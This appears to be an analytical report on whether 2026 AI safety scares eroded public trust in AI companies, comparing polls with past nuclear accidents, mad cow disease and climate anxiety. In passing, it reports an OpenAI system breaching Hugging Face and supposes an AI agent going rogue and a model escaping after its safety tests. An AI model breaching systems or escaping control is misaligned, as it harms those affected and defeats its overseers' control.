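Power bills were also an issue before July. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of the Americans who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as part of the reason, 64% gave water use and 41% gave noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so it could not have detected opposition based on fear of AI. UMass Poll reports a wider range of reasons, including land use, utility bills and a general distrust of AI and the industry. Some of the opposition to data centres therefore comes from distrust of AI, but neither poll shows how much of that distrust concerns catastrophe.

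In a June and July survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, and 11% expected a positive one. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Florida had sued in June. The October lawsuits came too late to affect the September polls but could have affected Pew's November survey.

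The fall in technology shares and the scandal at Nvidia also came after September. Pandey reports that Nvidia's shares fell 13% in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after revelations about his private life. They had lost nearly a quarter of their value since late October. Pew's 33% may therefore reflect these events as well as any effect of the safety scares on trust.

### Whether trust collapsed

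Pandey's article, which Axios headlined "AI's trust collapse", describes political, safety, financial and leadership crises. It cites votes, security incidents, share prices and scandals, but no survey of trust.

The data centre votes are the strongest of this evidence, because voting against a project takes more effort than complaining to a pollster, but they are weak evidence that safety fears caused a sudden change. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres had risen to 61% by July, when few people had known about the Hugging Face breach for more than a couple of weeks. UMass found 65% in September. The two polls are not directly comparable, but both offered a neutral option, and the figures suggest that most of the rise came before the September warnings. Pandey also notes that incumbents linked to data centres lost their seats, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Governor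 Greg Abbott of Texas. Both were Republicans in a year when voters preferred Democrats, so they might have lost anyway.

Share prices reflect expected profits rather than trust in AI's safety. An investor who thinks AI is safe may sell Nvidia because they doubt that data centres will ever earn back what they cost. Another may believe AI could destroy humanity but hold the shares because they expect large profits first. The leadership crisis looked less final two weeks after Jensen Huang resigned, when YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026) asked Americans about his return.

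In these surveys, trust in companies' use of AI was low and may have slipped further. "Collapse" is a less accurate description because it suggests that people trusted the industry until recently. Most Americans already lacked confidence in companies' handling of AI when Pew asked in February. The only measured decline in trust in companies' use of AI was a small one, Gallup's four-point fall from a low starting point, and Gallup's trust figure was still higher in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024.

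The safety scares could still have done damage that nobody measured. People who already had no trust in AI leaders could have grown angrier and acted on it, and the polls contain hints of this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported in September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But this preference may not have been new, since 75% in YouGov's spring survey already wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more.

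Quinnipiac could find out whether trust is now falling by repeating its September question about AI leaders. When about 24% of respondents have some trust, the margin of error for a change between two such polls is about four points. A fall to 21% could be chance, but a fall to 15% by the spring of 2027 would be a clear decline. Asking about human survival in the same interviews would show whether the people who were most afraid were also the least trusting.

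## What nuclear accidents, mad cow disease and climate fear did to trust

The AI scares of 2026 are only months old, so nobody knows how they will affect trust years later. Nuclear accidents, mad cow disease and climate change have much longer records. Those records also offer evidence on whether people lose trust because they are afraid or because institutions behave badly, a question AI polls have not settled.

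If fear itself lowers trust, the people in most danger should lose the most trust, whatever the authorities do, and regain it as they calm down. If the authorities' bad conduct lowers trust, people should lose trust in the institutions that misled or failed them, keep trusting those that helped, and still distrust the ones that failed them after the fear has passed.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. People feared a large release of radiation, and for four days neither the plant's managers nor the government knew how serious the accident was. About half the people living within 20 miles left home. The accident caused no immediate injuries. WITF's *The Three Mile Island accident and the enduring questions* (2019) reports that some residents still blame the accident for cancers in their families, though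 few if any studies support that link.

Metropolitan Edison, which owned the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, had consistently told the public that the plant was safe. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that after many years without an injury to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier warned that operators might wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, as others had done elsewhere. Nobody passed on new instructions, and the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

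During the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's operator was slow to confirm bad news. According to the President's Commission, the company lost its credibility with officials and journalists within three days. Pell (2020), in *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, also blames the company's blunders in dealing with the public for creating mistrust.

Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 American polls. Majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger, but people were divided about the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with 44% rating its performance positively and 41% negatively. A week after the accident, 67% thought nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. Many Americans therefore suspected the company of a cover-up while the public as a whole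 was hardly more afraid of the technology. The review cites no earlier poll about the company, so some of that suspicion may predate the accident.

Support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident but partly recovered. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point just after it, but their lead was back to 19 points by August. The President's Commission published its findings in late October, and opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls that autumn. No reactor was in trouble at the time, so news of past mistakes may have been enough to revive opposition, although the report also reminded people of the danger. By January, supporters were ahead again by 12 points.

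Near Three Mile Island, fear faded faster than distrust. *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979) surveyed people living within 20 miles of the plant. In April, 26% were as demoralized as the average patient at a community mental health centre. From May onward no more than 15% were, about the usual level. Distrust of federal and state officials and utilities also fell after April but then levelled off, and people still leaned towards distrust in August. The April sample included only 50 people, and nobody had surveyed the area before the accident, so the size of the initial loss of trust is unknown.

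One comparison in the same study supports the idea that fear caused the distrust. Mothers of young children near the plant distrusted the authorities more than similar mothers in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away. Both groups had the same governor and federal regulator, so those officials' record alone can't explain the difference. But the mothers near the plant had received the confused advice about whether to leave, and may have judged the officials more harshly because of it.

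*Longitudinal study of appraisal at Three Mile Island* (Goldsteen, Schorr and Goldsteen, 1989) tested a distrust-first model on people who had just lived through an accident. In the model, residents' trust in the authorities influences how much danger they perceive, which then affects their distress.

Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985. Prince-Embury and Rooney (1995), in *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island in 1985*, found that by 1989 residents had fewer psychological symptoms but less faith in experts and more fear of cancer. Fear could still have caused their lasting distrust, because a person can feel calm from day to day and still expect to fall ill.

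Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that after the accident, opposition to nuclear power rose in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, where 76% of people considered the accident serious or catastrophic. These polls measured support for nuclear power, not trust, but they suggest that people can take a foreign accident seriously without turning against their own country's nuclear industry.

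### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. People feared radiation in their food and schools, and eventually in Tokyo. The tsunami killed almost 16,000 people. Radiation caused no known deaths in the following months, but the evacuation killed some frail elderly patients.

Japanese officials and power companies had long assured the public that a severe accident could not happen. Two independent inquiries concluded that the 2011 Fukushima accident was man-made and preventable. *Disaster and political trust* (Uslaner and Yamamura, 2016) reports that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had falsified safety records and ignored warnings about earthquakes. After the meltdowns, the government at first withheld its forecasts of where the wind would carry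 radiation, which left some evacuees exposed.

*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared surveys taken before and after the Fukushima accident. The share of Japanese respondents who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% in January 2007 to 9% in July 2011. It was still 9% in 2013, according to PoliticsHome's *British public split on nuclear power*.

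A fall of ten points is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, but Fukushima may not explain all of it. Six months after the 2007 survey, an earthquake caused a radioactive leak at another Japanese plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Earlier accidents had also lowered trust, including one at Tokai in 1999 that killed two workers. *The Fukushima nuclear accident and environmental risk* reports that trust started to recover some time after Tokai, so such losses are not always permanent.

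Uslaner and Yamamura looked for wider damage to trust. They used surveys from Japan and six other Asian societies, taken in 2005–2008 and again in 2011–2012, in which people rated their trust in political institutions from 1 to 4. They subtracted the change in trust elsewhere from the change in Japan. This method, called difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that changed trust equally across the region.

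| Trust in | Change in Japan relative to all the other societies | Relative to Hong Kong only | Relative to Indonesia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Prime minister | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Political parties | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Parliament | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Local government | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.15 |

In the main comparison, trust in the national government fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while trust in local government held up. Uslaner and Yamamura argue that this was because local officials helped people rebuild and had no close ties to TEPCO, whereas national leaders were slow to help and seemed too friendly with the industry.

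The fall in trust in the national government is less than half as large, and only marginally significant, when Hong Kong or Indonesia is the only comparison, although the study describes its results as robust. Trust had also fallen in both places, without a nuclear accident. Japan changed prime minister four times between September 2007 and June 2010, which could have lowered trust in national politicians before the earthquake. The study also can't fully separate the effects of the nuclear accident from those of the tsunami. The contrast between national and local government is better supported because it appears in every comparison.

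Other evidence suggests that distrust spread further. *The improvised expert* describes surveys from the year after the accident in which trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations had fallen sharply, and fewer people considered officials or academics credible. Japan also had its largest protests in half a century.

Concern about nuclear safety eased more quickly than distrust, according to *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022), which compares Japanese surveys from 2010, 2013 and 2016. Outside Tohoku, the region around the plant, the share who were concerned or very concerned fell from 66.5% in 2013 to 54.9% in 2016. In 2016, 54% of respondents still distrusted TEPCO to manage nuclear safety and 46% distrusted the government. In both later surveys, more than half disagreed that the government had done enough to prevent another accident.

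The study concludes that the accident significantly affected perceived risk only in the short term. That seems too strong, because strong opposition to building more plants outside Tohoku rose from 8% in 2010 to 24% in 2013 and was still 18% in 2016. Each survey also questioned different people, and the study reports trust in TEPCO and the government only for 2013 and 2016, with no figure from before the accident.

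The same surveys offer weak evidence that distrust can cause fear of something else. About half of respondents in 2013, and about 30% in 2016, said that the government's handling of Fukushima had made them see climate change as a greater risk. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the question suggested the connection to them. But the connection is plausible, because someone who watches the government mishandle one danger may expect it to mishandle another.

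### Fukushima as seen from Britain

Britons reacted differently from the Japanese to the Fukushima accident. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power and Climate Change in Britain* (Poortinga, Pidgeon and colleagues, 2014) found that the share who were fairly or very concerned about nuclear power fell from 54% in 2010 to 47% in 2011, five months after the accident, and was 47% again in 2013. The 2011 survey was online and the others were face to face, which may account for some of the change.

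Confidence that the British government adequately regulated nuclear power was 33% in 2005, 39% in 2010 and 33% in 2013. Poortinga and colleagues describe this as relatively stable, but the six-point fall after 2010 is larger than sampling error would usually produce. Concern also fell over that period. If fear were the main influence on trust, trust should have risen as concern fell. No survey included the question in 2011 or 2012, so the fall in trust may have had nothing to do with Fukushima.

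Britons were in no danger from the reactors, and their own regulators had not failed, so comparing Britain with Japan can't show whether the Japanese lost trust out of fear or because of what their officials had done.

Britons could also explain the Fukushima accident away because they do not live with tsunamis. After Chernobyl in 1986, supporters of nuclear power tended to blame the particular reactor and its operators, while opponents blamed the technology. If an AI agent went rogue, people who like AI might similarly blame one careless company, while those who fear it might blame all AI companies.

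### Mad cow disease

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and it spread through feed made from the remains of other animals. People feared that they could catch it from beef. In 1989 a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

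On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, or mad cow disease. The European Union banned British beef within a week. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. Many had feared far more deaths, and one scientific estimate in 2000 had allowed for as many as 136,000.

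A public inquiry into mad cow disease, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. They had also taken sensible precautions, such as keeping cattle brains and spinal cords out of food, but sometimes too late and without enforcing them properly. The inquiry concluded that the campaign to reassure people had been a mistake, and that when the truth came out "the public felt that they had been betrayed". It recommended that governments be open about what they do not know.

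The Phillips findings matter for AI because they describe how officials lost the public's trust without lying. Officials worried that people would panic, so they presented a provisional opinion as if it were settled. A minister who thinks an AI disaster is unlikely could make the same mistake by announcing that the country's AI systems are safe.

We can't tell clearly from mad cow disease whether fear or officials' conduct damaged trust, because most people learned on the same day that they might be in danger and that officials had been wrong. Polls on general trust in ministers are little help. The polling company MORI found that 11% of Britons trusted government ministers to tell the truth in 1993 and 12% did in 1997. Trust was already so low that even a scandal of this size didn't visibly reduce it. It rose to 23% by 1999, after a change of government.

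The damage may have been greater for official advice on food and science. A House of Lords committee wrote in 2000 that BSE had shaken public confidence in scientific advice to government. Many commentators also blamed BSE for Britons' hostility to genetically modified food, which officials again described as safe. But Austrians were just as hostile, and more than a million of them signed a petition against gene technology in 1997, four years before Austria's first case of BSE.

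Britain responded in April 2000 by moving food safety from the agriculture ministry, which was also responsible for promoting farming, to a new Food Standards Agency. The agency answers to parliament through health ministers, can publish the advice it gives them, and holds its board meetings in public.

The agency seems to have won trust. In its *Food and You 2* surveys, which began in 2020, roughly three-quarters of people who knew something about the agency trusted it to make sure that food is safe and correctly described. This is limited evidence that trust recovered, because the surveys leave out people who know nothing about the agency and nobody had asked a comparable question before 1996. Deaths from the human form of the disease also peaked in 2000, so fear was fading during the agency's first years. Still, the country created a food regulator that most people who know about it trust,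 even though only about one person in eight had believed ministers.

### Young people and climate change

Climate change resembles existential risk more than a nuclear accident does, because it is partly a present harm and partly a forecast. Unlike with BSE, most governments have acknowledged the danger and promised to reduce it, so people who feel let down usually complain about inaction rather than false reassurance.

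*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Fifty-eight percent said their government was betraying them or future generations, and only about three in ten said it could be trusted. The Ecologist's *The crisis of youth climate anxiety* reports that 75% found the future frightening, including 72% in Britain, 81% in Portugal and 92% in the Philippines.

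Hickman and colleagues found that young people who were more distressed about climate change were also more likely to think that their government had failed and to feel betrayed by it. Medical Xpress' *Government inaction on climate change linked to psychological distress in young people* (2021) presents this as a link from inaction to distress, whereas the erosion view holds that distress leads to distrust. Hickman and colleagues surveyed each person only once, between 18 May and 7 June 2021, so their data fit both explanations.

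The survey has problems besides the unclear direction of cause. The researchers supplied the word "betraying" in a list of statements, so respondents who were only disappointed might have agreed with it. Mad in America's *Climate Anxiety and Government Distrust Pervasive Among Young People Worldwide* notes other limits that the researchers acknowledge. They did not use a standard measure of climate anxiety, a term with no settled definition, and they could reach only people with internet access. The survey also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when young people had other reasons to feel afraid and neglected.

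Differences between countries suggest that direct experience matters. Medical Xpress reports that young people in poorer countries were more worried, and that among richer countries worry was highest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires since 2017. But people who live through a wildfire may be frightened by it and also see how well their government copes, so this pattern can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of government performance either.

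Later studies have done little to settle whether worry or distrust comes first. Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando followed more than 2,000 Australian teenagers over eight years in *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents* (2022). A panel like theirs could show the order, but they examined depression and engagement with news and politics rather than trust in government.

The largest experiment has a similar gap, because its main outcomes did not include trust in government. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A frightening text about the consequences of climate change made people more willing to share information about it on social media, but less willing to do a tedious task that paid for trees to be planted.

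### Separating fear from conduct

Disasters that the authorities handled well are a better test of whether fear or official conduct changes trust, because fear should lower it and good conduct should raise it. Uslaner and Yamamura describe a study of the 2010 Russian wildfires. Half of Russians blamed the government for the fires, but it quickly rebuilt villagers' lost homes, and trust in government rose substantially in the affected areas.

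Something similar happened in Germany in August 2002, when the Elbe flooded a few weeks before a national election and Gerhard Schröder's government sent generous aid. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011), Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the response raised his party's vote in the affected areas by about seven percentage points. Voters may have been grateful for the money without trusting the government more or feeling confident in its flood defences. But people in both countries had been in real danger, and they did not think less of those in power afterwards.

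An institution's behaviour therefore seems to explain more than public fear does about whether it loses trust and for how long. The main evidence against this is the comparison of mothers in Pennsylvania, where the danger differed more than the officials' behaviour did.

Fear may still be necessary for people to lose trust, because bad conduct often goes unnoticed until something frightening happens. The warning about emergency cooling sat in a company's files for 13 months, and few Americans would have heard of it if the reactor had not melted down. In Japan, some of TEPCO's falsified records had been public knowledge since 2002, but the largest protests in decades came only after a meltdown. After an accident, people ask who was responsible, and what they learn determines whom they stop trusting.

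### How far the comparison with AI holds

Existential risk from AI is a forecast, so there is no past catastrophe to investigate. The inquiries into Three Mile Island, Fukushima and BSE could show what officials had known and failed to do, because something specific had gone wrong. A person who reads that AI could kill everyone gets no such evidence about anyone's conduct. Smaller failures could provide that evidence, such as when an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face in July 2026. If investigators found that OpenAI had ignored a warning like the one about emergency cooling, the nuclear cases suggest that trust in the company would fall and stay low, even though the breach did limited harm.

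Fear of AI catastrophe may also fade more slowly than fear of nuclear accidents has. Residents near Three Mile Island calmed down within weeks because the reactor was under control. A forecast of extinction offers no similar point at which people can feel safe again. Climate change is a closer match in this respect, but its effect on trust has the weakest evidence of the three cases.

Unlike Metropolitan Edison and the British agriculture ministry, AI developers warn of the danger themselves. A company that has called its technology potentially catastrophic can hardly be caught hiding the danger, so a betrayal like the one Britons felt in 1996 is less likely. It could still happen over a narrower promise. If a company said a particular model had passed its safety tests and the model then escaped, the company's general warnings about AI would not excuse it. They might make things worse, since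 nobody could say the company hadn't understood the danger.

The earlier cases are a closer match for governments. Ministers who want investment in AI have an economic reason to sound reassuring, as the agriculture ministry did when it defended beef, and the same kind of scientific uncertainty to cover up. But American officials have less to answer for than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, because the commission had licensed and inspected the plant at Three Mile Island, while the AI safety accord of September 2026 is voluntary. People might blame officials for not making rules rather than for failing to enforce them, which is closer to what young people say about governments and climate change.

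Finally, trust in those responsible for AI was already low before the scares. Low trust can fall further, as it did in Japan, and a poll can make the loss look small. The share of people with confidence in Japan's nuclear rules fell by only ten percentage points, but that was more than half of it. In September, 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. A fall of the same proportion would leave about 11%.
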